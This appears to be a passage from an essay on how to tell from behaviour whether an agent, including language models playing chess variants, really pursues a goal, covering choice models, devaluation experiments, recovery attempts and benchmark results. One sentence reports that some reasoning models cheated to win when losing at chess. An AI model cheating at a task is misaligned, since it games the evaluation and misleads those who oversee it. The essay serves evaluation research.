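Watching more games does not help, because the argument already applies to an observer who knows what the agent would do in every situation. Choosing the simplest explanation does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Saying that the agent wants to lose is about as simple as saying that it wants to win, because the program needs only two extra minus signs. The last two combinations in the table are among the simplest possible, because they require little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic account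 of a human player is longer, because it must include the player's particular biases.

They also object to models that treat mistakes as random noise around the best choice, as the choice model does. People make systematic mistakes, and an observer who expects only noise will read a repeated mistake as a preference. Most of the chess masters in Bilalić and colleagues' experiment missed the three-move mate and settled for the familiar five-move one. The choice model, with higher values for shorter mates, would suggest that the masters preferred the longer mate, even though they were looking for the shortest one.

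Uncertainty about an agent's beliefs creates a similar problem, even if the agent always makes the best choice given those beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that has correctly learned how two treatments affect its patients. It then has to treat new patients whose blood pressure another drug holds at a fixed level. Two sets of causal beliefs fit everything the AI has seen and done. Under one, the first treatment succeeds in 20% of the new patients and the second in 80%. Under the other, the rates are 80% and 40%. The AI would choose a different treatment under each set, and observers can't tell from its record which set it holds.

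Bellot and colleagues prove that if an agent knows only that something has changed, and not how, its past behaviour does not rule out any choice. A chess player who hears that captures now work differently, but not how, is in roughly this position. Even if she wants to win as much as ever, an observer cannot use her years of ordinary chess to say anything certain about what she will do.

The proofs show that records from several environments give tighter predictions than a record from one. In the medical example, knowing more about what causes what also tightens the predictions. Allowing for imperfect choice makes predictions looser, but not useless if the imperfection has a limit. Bellot and colleagues consider an agent that reliably avoids an option only if another is better by more than some amount λ. With λ = 0.4, an agent that wants to win might play a move worth 0.5 when another is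 worth 0.8, but it should not play one worth 0.2.

The choice model is a real test only if β is limited in this way. If β can take any value, no record can count against a goal, because setting β to 0 makes the goal predict exactly as well as random choice. Suppose separate tests show that the agent in the 20-position example compares positions under the new rules well enough for a β of at least 6. If it wanted to win, it should then have found the best move about 84% of the time, but it did so only half the time. With β = 6, the same 20 choices favour random choice over the new-rules goal by about 850 to 1, whereas with β = 2 they favoured the goal by 3.6 to 1.

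Other restrictions rule out the stranger explanations. Requiring β to be positive rules out an agent that wants to lose and always acts against its wishes. Requiring goals to concern outcomes, rather than the moves themselves, rules out an agent that wants to play exactly the moves it played. MacDermott and colleagues recommend a restriction like the second one because any agent with fixed habits is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions. However, restricting goals to outcomes also excludes the goal of playing as usual, which an observer would then have to treat as a habit.

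Armstrong and Mindermann call such restrictions *normative assumptions*. Nobody can derive these assumptions from behaviour alone, but people must share many of them, because they often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational. Tests of skill do not remove the need for these assumptions, because an agent that wanted to lose but always acted against that wish could also pass the tests.

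Someone who rejects all these assumptions cannot conclude from an agent's moves that it wants to win, or from its bad moves that it has no goal. Both inferences need an assumption about the agent's skill, and the second usually needs a stronger one.

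## Recovery attempts and sensitivity to the outcome

The choice model treats each position separately, so it doesn't capture how an agent's play changes once a game starts to go wrong. Suppose two players each lose all ten of their atomic chess games. When the first player falls behind, she moves her king next to the opposing king and tries to keep it there. Ordinary chess forbids this, but in atomic chess it is a good defence because her opponent can't capture her king without blowing up his own. He keeps moving his king away and wins anyway. When the second player falls behind, he goes on developing his pieces as if the game had just begun. Their scores are the same, but the first player's moves changed in a way that fits trying not to lose.

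A *recovery attempt* is a change of behaviour after a setback that makes the original outcome more likely again. In chess, saving a draw from a lost position counts, since half a point is the best result still within reach. Such attempts can easily have no effect on the score. A player who raises her chance of a draw from 1% to 5% in each of ten games will still lose all ten about 60% of the time. Everitt and colleagues looked for recovery by observing whether models rebuilt a fallen tower.

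### Unwilling or unable

Even infants respond to a person's behaviour as well as to its outcome. Völter, Lonardo and colleagues (2023), in *Unwilling or unable?*, describe a 2005 experiment by Behne and colleagues in which an experimenter either kept a toy from an infant, by teasing the infant with it or playing with it herself, or tried to pass it over but clumsily dropped it. The infant got no toy in either case. From nine months, infants were more impatient when the experimenter was unwilling than when she was clumsy, reaching for the toy and looking away from her more often.

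Call, Hare and colleagues (2004), in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, ran a similar test with 12 chimpanzees in a zoo. The experimenter normally passed pieces of fruit through a small opening in a clear panel, but in some trials the fruit never arrived. She might pull it back teasingly, drop it, or find that the hole was too small. The chimpanzees' reactions differed as follows:

| Comparison | Begging and assertive behaviour | Leaving the testing station |
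|---|---|---|
| Teasing and clumsy | No significant difference | Sooner when teased |
| Teasing and blocked | More when teased | No significant difference |

Each measure therefore distinguished teasing from only one kind of inability. The evidence is more uneven than the paper's summary, which reports more behaviours and earlier departures when the experimenter was unwilling.

Völter and colleagues repeated the test with 96 pet dogs. An earlier study had found a difference in dogs, but its experimenter said "ha-ha!" when teasing and "oops!" when clumsy, and the dogs could walk round to the food she dropped. Völter and colleagues kept the experimenter silent and the food out of reach. The dogs still reacted more impatiently to teasing, although they showed no measurable preference for either experimenter afterwards.

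In the dog experiment, the clumsy experimenter brought the sausage to the hole, dropped it, picked it up and tried again. The teasing experimenter also brought it to the hole repeatedly, but pulled it away each time. Both made zero deliveries, so counting deliveries would not distinguish them. An observer can tell them apart by what caused each failure and whether the next movement counteracted it.

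Sceptics reply that the animals may have learned a rule about surface behaviour, such as "a hand that pulls back brings no food". Call and Tomasello (2008), in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, accept that such a rule could explain almost any single experiment, but find it implausible as an explanation for the whole range. In one experiment, chimpanzees left sooner if a human had been playing with a box of food than if she had been trying to open it, even though her behaviour was identical in both conditions when they had to react.

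The dispute over what chimpanzees understand matters less for judging a player than the fact that the experimenters were acting. In every condition, they intended to keep the food from the animal. The clumsy experimenter's repeated efforts looked like attempts to deliver it because she knew what such attempts look like. A program trained on records of people struggling to save lost games might likewise reproduce the struggle without aiming to save the game. Recovery is better evidence of a goal when the rule change makes the familiar methods useless and the agent has to find new ones, as with the king march in atomic chess.

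The same distinction applies to things an animal never does. Yamamoto (2021), in *"Unwilling" versus "Unable"*, gives examples of social and cultural behaviours that chimpanzees have the cognitive basis for but do not show in everyday life. They may lack the motive rather than the ability, as may an animal that ignores the mark in the mirror test.

### Making the outcome worthless

An experimenter can also remove an outcome's value, rather than block the outcome, and see whether the agent still works for it. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then made one group averse to the earned food and a control group averse to the free food. In this kind of experiment, researchers create the aversion by making the rats ill with an injection after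 they eat (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*). When the rats returned to the lever, those averse to the earned food pressed it less than the control group did.

The lever delivered no food during this test. If it had, the rats could have stopped pressing because each press brought something nasty. Instead, they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that the lever produced this food and that this food was bad. The control group had acquired an equally strong aversion, so illness or a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. A pure habit of pressing would have continued at the same rate in both groups.

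A matching experiment in a game needs two outcomes to stand in for the two foods. In King of the Hill, a player can win by checkmate or by bringing the king to the centre. After an agent has played many games, the experimenter tells one copy of it that checkmate now ends the game with no points, and another copy that reaching the centre does. Both copies then choose moves in the same positions, where either plan is possible, without learning how any game ends. An agent that plays for points should turn away from whichever plan no longer earns them. If the new rule merely confuses the agent, it may play worse in both conditions, but it won't show this shift. Comparing the two conditions therefore distinguishes a change of aim from a general fall in play, which a win rate cannot do.

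The analogy is imperfect because the injection changes what the rat likes, while the new rule changes only what the agent gets for checkmate. An agent that wants checkmate for its own sake would keep pursuing it and so appear to be acting out of habit.

Long practice can also explain insensitivity to a devalued outcome. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes how animals adjust to the devaluation after moderate training but not after very long training, a finding first made by Adams and replicated many times. A player that has spent years on ordinary chess resembles the animals with very long training.

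An animal may also know that the food is bad without yet using that knowledge in everything it does. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a sugar solution. Some rats then received one injection that made them ill right after a session with the sugar, while others received it six hours later. The next day, with no sugar available, the rats injected right away performed the second action less than the others did, but performed the first action just as often. In a second experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar again after their illness also cut back on the first action. Similarly, a player might stop delivering checkmate when it is worthless but still choose openings that prepare for it. An experimenter should therefore look at late moves as well as early ones, and let the agent play a few complete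 games under the new payoffs before the test.

In several studies of people, participants pressed keys to earn two snacks, ate one of them until they were tired of it, and then could press again. Many kept pressing for that snack, which some researchers took as a sign of habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, point out that these participants may have wanted the snack for later or pressed out of boredom. They replaced the food with money, so that one of the outcomes began to cost the participants something. Most of the 107 students in the analysis adjusted, and three days of training made them no more habitual than one day did. Habit-like behaviour was more common among participants who had misunderstood the new instructions. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five earlier experiments in which longer training also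 failed to strengthen habits in people, although participants still responded to some extent for outcomes that had lost their value.

Before concluding from an agent's persistence that it is following a script, researchers need to know that the outcome has lost its value for the agent. In a game, they should test whether the agent understands what each ending is now worth, as well as how the pieces move.

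### How a losing player tries to save a game

A chess player who is behind may play in ways that make little sense in a level game. If she is a rook down, she avoids equal trades, because her opponent's extra rook matters more as the board empties. She also tries to repeat the position or give perpetual check, because a draw saves half a point.

She may also aim for stalemate, a draw that occurs when the player to move is not in check but has no legal move. Suppose White has a king on h1 and a queen on d5, while Black has a king on h8, a queen on g3, a rook on b2 and pawns on g7 and h6. Black threatens checkmate by moving the queen to h2. White moves her queen to g8, giving check. Black's king has no safe square and no other black piece can capture the queen, so the king must take it. White now has only her king, which isn't in check and can't move, so the game is drawn even though she gave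 up her queen for no material in return.

Her choice depends on a rule that an experimenter can change. In Chinese chess, a player without a legal move loses (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026, *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*). If ordinary chess adopted this rule, the queen sacrifice would lose at once, and a player who wanted the half point would stop making it, while a player who had merely memorised the trick would keep making it.

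Traps are harder to recognise because an engine often rates them as bad moves. Suppose that in a lost position a solid move loses 95% of the time and draws 5% of the time. It is worth 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 points on average. A trap loses immediately if the opponent sees through it, which happens 80% of the time, and otherwise draws, so it is worth 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10 points. The trap is worth four times as much, but an engine that assumes the best reply will count it as another mistake. Judged by centipawn loss, a player who is trying hard to save the game can therefore appear to be playing much worse.

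In a level position the same gamble would be foolish. If the solid move is worth 0.50 points and the trap wins 20% of the time and loses otherwise, the trap is worth only 0.20 points. A player who cares about the result should set such traps when she is behind and avoid them when she isn't.

### Comparing play when behind and when level

This contrast suggests a measure. The experimenter collects positions that offer both a recovery move, such as declining an exchange or heading for a repetition, and a reasonable ordinary move. In half of them the agent is behind, and in the other half it is level. The two halves should be alike in other ways, such as the number of pieces on the board. Let b be the share of recovery moves when the player is behind and l the share when it is level. Then

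recovery = (b − l) for the agent − (b − l) for a recall-only player.

The second term is necessary because losing positions look different from level ones, and a player can associate different moves with them without caring about the result. Human players try to save lost games, so a program that only imitates their games will partly imitate this too. Here is an invented example for declining exchanges:

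| | Behind | Level | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 70% | 45% | +25 points |
| Recall-only player | 58% | 46% | +12 points |

The agent's recovery is 13 percentage points. If each of the four percentages is based on 200 positions, the 95% confidence interval runs from just below 0 to about 26 points, so the difference could be due to chance. With 1,000 positions for each percentage, the interval narrows to between 7 and 19 points. As a further check, the experimenter could add positions in which the agent is ahead, where a player who wants to win should seek the exchanges she would otherwise avoid.

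A good stand-in for the recall-only player should be about as strong as the agent. *Playing Dumb* (2026) studies Maia-2, a network that predicts the moves of human players at a chosen rating, including their mistakes. An experimenter could set the rating to match the agent's strength. Maia-2 may do more than recall, though, since it might compute some of a move's consequences to predict what a person would play. The paper tests whether a lower rating changes how Maia-2 uses knowledge it still has.

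An agent that imitates players can also keep playing badly after a mistake instead of trying to recover. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) examines models that play by predicting the next character in the record of a game. The researchers started some games with 20 random moves and had the models continue against Stockfish. Adding a pattern associated with highly rated players to the models' internal activity significantly improved their play in these games. One possible explanation is that the random opening had led the models to predict the moves of weak players. Such a model could also start predicting a weak player's moves after a single blunder of its own, and so appear to have given up. Showing the agent the lost position without the moves that led to it would avoid this problem.

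How hard an agent should try to recover also depends on how the game is scored. In *Game Arena*'s poker matches, both players start every hand with the same number of chips, and the score is the average amount won. A model that has lost heavily therefore has no reason to take greater risks on the next hand, though it may have learned something about its opponent. It would have good reason to take them if the score depended only on who won the match.

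### Language models in losing positions

In the chess games of *Game Arena*, the weaker models' chances of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, fell steadily after a roughly level opening. The models also needed more retries later in the game because they proposed illegal or badly written moves. Both patterns could occur without a loss of interest, because late positions are less familiar than openings, and a model that makes a mistake on every tenth move will decline steadily even while trying its best.

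Chai and colleagues tested play closer to the moment of defeat. They gave 12 language models 119 Chinese chess endgames in which the model's side could force checkmate against a strong engine. Each model tried every position three times with a full view of the board and three times without updates to it. With the full view, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, won only 22.1% of its games.

Most models had little chance to recover from a slip. In 81 of the positions, the defender was threatening mate in one, and 23.8% of the full-view attempts at these ended after the model's first move and the engine's reply. Across all positions, 142 of the 178 full-view wins took exactly the number of moves a computer search had found beforehand. Counting attempts both with and without the full view, 15 wins took more than four times that number, all in a single position where a simpler program defended and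 lost by checking forever. Models that won more often also held out longer in the games they lost, so how long a model holds out is partly a measure of its skill.

Gemini showed one apparent sign of reduced effort in the games it lost. It used 14.0% of its commands for written reasoning in games it won, but only 2.4% in games it lost. GPT-5.5's share was similar in both, at 24.4% in wins and 21.2% in losses. Gemini may have reasoned less because it was losing, or lost because it reasoned too little. To find out which, an experimenter would have to randomly assign Gemini to lost or level positions and compare its reasoning from the first move. Neither Chai and colleagues nor *Game Arena* made that comparison.

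Researchers found in 2025 that some reasoning models tried to win by cheating when they were losing at chess, which is hard to reconcile with indifference to the result.

### Loops, resignations and missing skill

A player may repeat a position to save a game or by accident. The network that learned to copy Stockfish drew many games by accidental repetition because it could not see earlier positions. In 16 of Chai and colleagues' full-view games, a model kept giving check until the position had occurred three times. In ordinary chess, this is a standard way for a losing player to get a draw. But the models were told that no draw was available, and a player who checks forever loses under the rules of Chinese chess. The models may have been stuck in a loop or trying for a checkmate that wasn't there. Making a draw worth nothing would help to show whether a player is repeating in order to draw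 or is stuck in a loop, since only the first should stop.

Resignation is just as easy to misread. It made up 9.3% of the models' commands in the last quarter of their unsuccessful full-view games. The instructions allowed a model to resign if its position was truly lost. Playing on had very little value, because a draw would have counted as a failure and the engine almost never falls for a trap. Resigning is better evidence of a player's aim when the opponent is fallible and half a point is still possible.

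Recovery also takes skill. A player who doesn't realise she is losing has no reason to change her play, and a player who does realise it may still miss the queen sacrifice on g8. The experimenter can ask the agent which side is ahead before asking for a move, and can test separately whether it finds a stalemate when told to look for one.

Without such tests, finding recovery is much stronger evidence than failing to find it. Suppose an agent that wants to win but plays the variant weakly shows clear recovery in 30% of experiments, and an agent without that goal shows it in 3%. Seeing recovery then favours the goal by 0.30 / 0.03, or 10 to 1, while not seeing it counts against the goal by only 0.97 / 0.70, or about 1.4 to 1.

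## When a fall in play does count against a goal

Lost games, bad moves and missing recovery attempts are all weak evidence against a goal as long as poor skill might explain them. A critic can fairly object that this makes it impossible to refute the claim that an agent has a goal. If the agent misses a win, a defender of the claim can say it didn't see the win. If it did see the win, the defender can say it failed to use what it saw, and if it used that and still lost, that the variant was too hard. Without a limit on such excuses, someone could defend the claim that any object, even a stone, wants to win at atomic chess.

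*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* has a similar example, in which a "cheese-craving stone" replaces a mouse looking for cheese. The stone can't move, so it would behave the same whether it craved cheese or had no aim.

The objection also has a mathematical form. Besides showing that any goal is compatible with any behaviour, Armstrong and Mindermann identify the missing piece of information. The probability of some behaviour, given a goal, is

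P(behaviour | goal) = Σ_p P(behaviour | goal, p) × P(p),

where p stands for a way of turning goals into actions. Until someone says how probable each p is, the left-hand side has no value. "It wants to win" therefore predicts nothing without a claim about how well the agent plays.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that observers can reasonably guess that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, which makes it easier to work out what the animal believes. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are often uncertain.

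### What to commit to before the test

A claim about a goal can fail a test if it comes with a limit on the agent's mistakes, as with β in the choice model. Like Langosco and colleagues' test, *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares an agent that has a goal with a "device" that has none. Its agent picks one of the best actions for its goal with probability 1 − ε, where ε is the agent's error rate.

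Orseau and colleagues average over every error rate from 0 to 1. This is convenient, but too generous for judging a chess player. Suppose an agent faces ten positions with four legal moves each, and one move is best for the supposed goal. The table compares the goal with purely random choice:

| Best moves chosen | Goal with any error rate | Goal with an error rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 95,000 to 1 for the goal | 370,000 to 1 for the goal |
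| 3 of 10 | 2.8 to 1 against | 29,000 to 1 against |
| 0 of 10 | 1.6 to 1 for the goal | 560 million to 1 against |

If the claim that an agent wants to find the best move allows for any error rate, a record in which the agent never finds that move slightly supports the claim, because an error rate near 100% predicts this result. If the error rate is fixed at 10%, the same record is strong evidence against the claim.

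Someone who asserts a goal should therefore write down a few things before the games begin:

- the outcome the agent is supposed to want, such as a win under the rules in force
- the tests of skill it has to pass before its choices count
- the lowest success rate that fits the goal once it has passed them
- the rival explanation, such as random choice or playing by the old rules

A new excuse can justify a new experiment, but it can't rescue a claim that has already failed.

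According to Arghal and colleagues, behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if everything relevant is observable, the agent chooses optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments, and the observer can design those environments. They consider these assumptions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. A critic who takes every failure in a variant to show that the agent lacks the goal is assuming perfect generalisation.

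### Conditions for a telling drop

Playing worse under new rules is strong evidence that an agent is not trying to win under them if it understands the new rules, can carry out the subtasks, faces positions no harder than those it handles in the standard game, has ample time to think, and made the recorded moves itself. If its errors also favour no particular outcome, the worse play counts against other goals too.

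Testing the subtasks matters most for language models. An ordinary chess program stores the board and the rules explicitly, as *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) explains, while a language model has to keep track of the pieces itself. Researchers therefore need to test its tracking before they can judge its strategy. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) tested whether models could give the position after one to five moves and whether they could choose the better of two candidate moves. All the models did poorly on both tests, so their weak chess is very little evidence about what they were trying to do.

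Models given more thinking time often also make fewer errors in following the instructions. In *LLM CHESS*, language models played against an opponent that moved at random. Models without extended reasoning won 0.7% of their games and lost 71.9% by failing to follow the instructions. Reasoning models won 45.4% and lost 24.4% that way. They drew the remaining 30.2%, so almost all their defeats came from failing to submit a proper move rather than from the opponent's play. Listing the legal moves in the prompt doesn't fully solve this, because some models in *ChessArena* still chose illegal ones. To check that thinking time is ample, an experimenter can keep raising the limit until the results stop improving.

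Equal difficulty is the hardest condition to meet when comparing whole games. Adding explosions to chess changes how difficult it is, whereas reflecting a grid does not. Single positions are easier to match for difficulty, especially if they require no planning.

### Wins in one move

The most useful test is therefore a position where the new rules allow an immediate win. The agent only has to notice the winning move and have winning as its goal. It doesn't need to plan far ahead or judge unclear positions well.

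The winning move should look bad under the old rules, as when a queen captures a defended pawn next to the enemy king in atomic chess. Otherwise an agent could find it by habit. The experimenter should also ask a fresh copy of the agent whether a position contains an immediate win and, if so, which move it is. Some of these positions should contain no win, so that the question doesn't give away the answer. If an agent reliably names such wins but doesn't play them, its poor play counts much more strongly against the goal than if it couldn't name them. This evidence still isn't conclusive, because a direct question may prompt the agent to look for a win it would otherwise overlook.

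Language models have often missed immediate wins. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Grid-Based Game Competitions* (2024) counted missed chances to win or block in noughts and crosses and Connect Four. In Connect Four, the models missed chances to block more often than chances to win. *Who is a Better Player* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament between 20 models in which Gemini 2.0 Flash overlooked a simple win at noughts and crosses. Gemini 2.0 Flash also had the highest average rating in the tournament, so a single miss shows very little.

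Even mate in one in ordinary chess can be difficult for language models. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave models 25 such puzzles and listed every piece and every legal move in the prompt. GPT-5 solved 96%, Gemini 3 Pro 84%, GPT-5-chat 44% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 16%. Across a larger set of puzzles, GPT-5 used about 12,200 tokens per answer and GPT-5-chat about 900, so thinking time may explain part of the gap between those two, but not the gap between Gemini and Claude, which both used about 3,200. All four models now have successors, but the range of scores shows why an experimenter needs a baseline from the standard game. A model that misses most ordinary mates in one will probably miss explosions too, whatever its goal.

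Mishra, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *TTT-Bench*, tested immediate wins in ordinary noughts and crosses and in three new games based on it. The table gives the percentage of wins that two of their models found:

| Winning pattern | QwQ-32B | EXAONE-Deep-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Three in a row on one grid | 98.1 | 99.8 |
| Three in a row on either of two joined grids | 96.1 | 95.6 |
| Four stones forming a small square | 75.6 | 96.5 |
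| Four corners in one plane on either of two joined cubes | 63.1 | 42.2 |

EXAONE found nearly every winning square but fewer than half the wins on the cubes. It had to say where a player should move next in both cases, so a sudden loss of interest in winning is a poor explanation for the drop. The cubes are harder to picture from a written description, and Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that this may have caused some of the failures. A model that considers only the faces of a cube will also miss some wins, because a winning plane may cut through the cube diagonally.

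A miss can therefore still be a failure of perception. *TsuGO* (2026), which examines wrong answers to problems in the board game Go, found that models seldom misread the starting position, but when they did, the misplaced stone spoiled every later calculation. More often, they lost track of the board over several moves or never considered the right line. One-move wins remove most of the need to follow long lines, so misreading probably causes a larger share of the misses on them.

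### The program that missed all 20 wins

*Artifact-to-Capability* (Ban, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) shows how misleading an unbroken record of misses can be. The study used Gomoku, in which players take turns placing stones on a 15 × 15 board and the first to get five in a row wins. Three systems built on the same language model learned from their own games. The researchers then froze them and tested them on 1,876 fixed positions, for which a separate program listed the acceptable moves. Two of the systems also played 20 games against a programmed opponent.

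One system, Voyager, had an immediate win available in all 20 games but never took it, and it lost every game. A version of another system, DGM, took all 19 of its immediate wins and won 19 games. Someone who saw only these figures might conclude that DGM wanted to win and Voyager didn't.

In all 20 positions, Voyager and its opponent were each one move from winning. Voyager's code checked for an opposing threat first, so it blocked the opponent and never reached the lines that looked for its own win. The block didn't help, because the opponent had a second way to complete five. The language model had written this code earlier and was not choosing the moves, so the missed wins are not evidence that the model was indifferent to winning.

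These 20 failures were also not independent, because the games followed only four different sequences of moves. When Ban and colleagues removed a component that built up attacks, the program won all 20 games with the same two checks in the same order, because its games went differently.

The fixed positions alone would not have revealed the problem, since Voyager chose an acceptable move in 1,076 of the 1,756 positions in the larger of the two sets. The contrast between positions and games was even sharper for DGM. Its initial program chose acceptable moves in 48.7% of that set and won all 20 games against the programmed opponent, while the next version reached 78.6% and lost all 20. Experimenters should therefore test whether an agent takes immediate wins both in isolated positions and during games.

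In the third system, Reflexion, the language model chose the moves itself. Without notes from earlier games, about half its moves were illegal, and only 16% of its legal moves in the larger set were acceptable. But the researchers limited each answer to 512 tokens, and the model had to reconstruct the board from a list of coordinates. Its poor moves don't meet the conditions on skill and thinking time, so they are very weak evidence about its goal.

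### From three observations to a conclusion

Once the record is clean and the difficulty is matched, an observer can combine evidence on whether the agent's skills are intact, whether its errors are aimed, and whether it tries to recover. Its skills are intact if it passes the comprehension check and the subtasks when given enough time. Its errors are aimed if they favour some outcome or pattern more than chance would.

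| Skills intact? | Errors aimed? | Recovery? | Best-supported conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | At the new win | Yes | Goal with weak skill |
| No | At the new win | No | Goal with weak skill, less firmly |
| No | At something else | Yes or no | Undecided |
| No | No | Towards the new win | Goal with weak skill, less firmly |
| No | No | No | Undecided |
| Yes | At the new win | Yes or no | Goal with a weakness that the tests missed |
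| Yes | At another outcome | Towards that outcome | A different goal |
| Yes | At moves that suited the old rules | No | Script-following |
| Yes | No | Towards the new win | Undecided |
| Yes | No | No | No goal shown |

Any other combination is also undecided. Weak skills never lead to "no goal shown", because they could hide a goal completely. Even with intact skills, "no goal shown" means only that the tests found no goal. The agent may have a goal that nobody thought to test for.

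The following case is invented. An agent scores 80% against a fixed opponent in ordinary chess and 20% in atomic chess. Its defender says that it wants to win under whatever rules are in force. She commits to a prediction: if the agent can name at least 90% of immediate wins when asked, it will play at least 45 out of 60. An agent that really took 85% of such wins would fall short of 45 only about 1.4% of the time. The experimenter then proceeds as follows:

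1. He checks the record. Every move matches the agent's raw answer, and none of the answers ran out of room.
2. He asks 20 questions about what an explosion removes. The agent answers all of them correctly.
3. He asks for immediate wins. The agent names 57 of 60, and correctly says that there is none in 58 of 60 other positions.
4. He checks difficulty and time. In ordinary chess positions with similar numbers of legal moves, the agent plays 58 of 60 mates in one. Doubling its thinking time changes none of the results.
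5. He gives it 60 new atomic positions and asks only for a move. Each contains a winning capture that would be a blunder in ordinary chess. The agent plays 6 of the 60 wins, so the defender's prediction fails.
6. He examines the 54 misses. In 47 of them, the agent played the best move by the standards of ordinary chess. When he shows it the same 60 positions under ordinary rules, it plays that move 49 times.
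7. He looks for recovery. The agent chooses a recovery move in 28 of 200 losing positions and 26 of 200 level ones.

The agent's skills are intact, its errors follow the old rules and it shows no clear recovery, so the evidence best supports the conclusion that it is following a script. It can say how to win under the new rule, but the rule hardly affects its moves. A hidden goal of checkmate would not explain this well, because an agent with that goal would still need to stop its own king from exploding.

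The conclusion depends on the agent's result in step 3. If it had named only 20 of the 60 wins, its skills would not be intact and the case would be undecided, even with the same games and errors. The conclusion also covers only atomic chess. In ordinary chess, the agent's usual moves are good ones, and these tests don't show whether it chooses them in order to win.

### Good play doesn't prove a goal either

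An observer can also make the reverse mistake and treat good play in a variant as proof that an agent wants to win. The network that Mészáros and colleagues trained to copy Stockfish never won or lost a game in training, but it learned patterns that carried over to new positions. On puzzles with combinations of pieces that the researchers had removed from its training data, it found Stockfish's first choice 67.7% of the time, compared with 70.5% on familiar puzzles. A network can even play better than those it copies. Mészáros and colleagues describe earlier work in which a network that learned to predict people's moves outplayed all of them, because it averaged out their individual mistakes.

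Some accounts of agency would still credit such a network with a goal. Orseau and colleagues point out that the part of AlphaGo that proposes moves plays Go at a high level even without search. Describing it as a mechanism takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" describes its behavior briefly. They conclude that there can be strong reason to describe even a purely reactive system in terms of goals. But if pursuing a goal means choosing actions for their expected outcome, the network may not be doing so, even if the description is useful.

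A score can also rise while the choice of legal moves gets worse. When Reflexion had access to its notes from earlier games, its share of acceptable moves in the larger set of Gomoku positions rose from 8.0% to between 9.2% and 10.3%, but only because it made fewer illegal moves. Among its legal moves, the acceptable share fell from 16.0% to between 11.6% and 14.5%.

Finding the right move is informative in the same positions where missing it is. Suppose an agent that wants to win would find a certain move 95% of the time, and a player with only old habits would find it 90% of the time. Seeing the move then multiplies the odds that the agent wants to win by only about 1.06 (0.95 / 0.90). If the player with only old habits would find it just 5% of the time, seeing it multiplies those odds by 19. Even then, the agent may have copied the move from recorded games of the variant. Many atomic chess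 games are available online, so a newly invented rule would be a better test.
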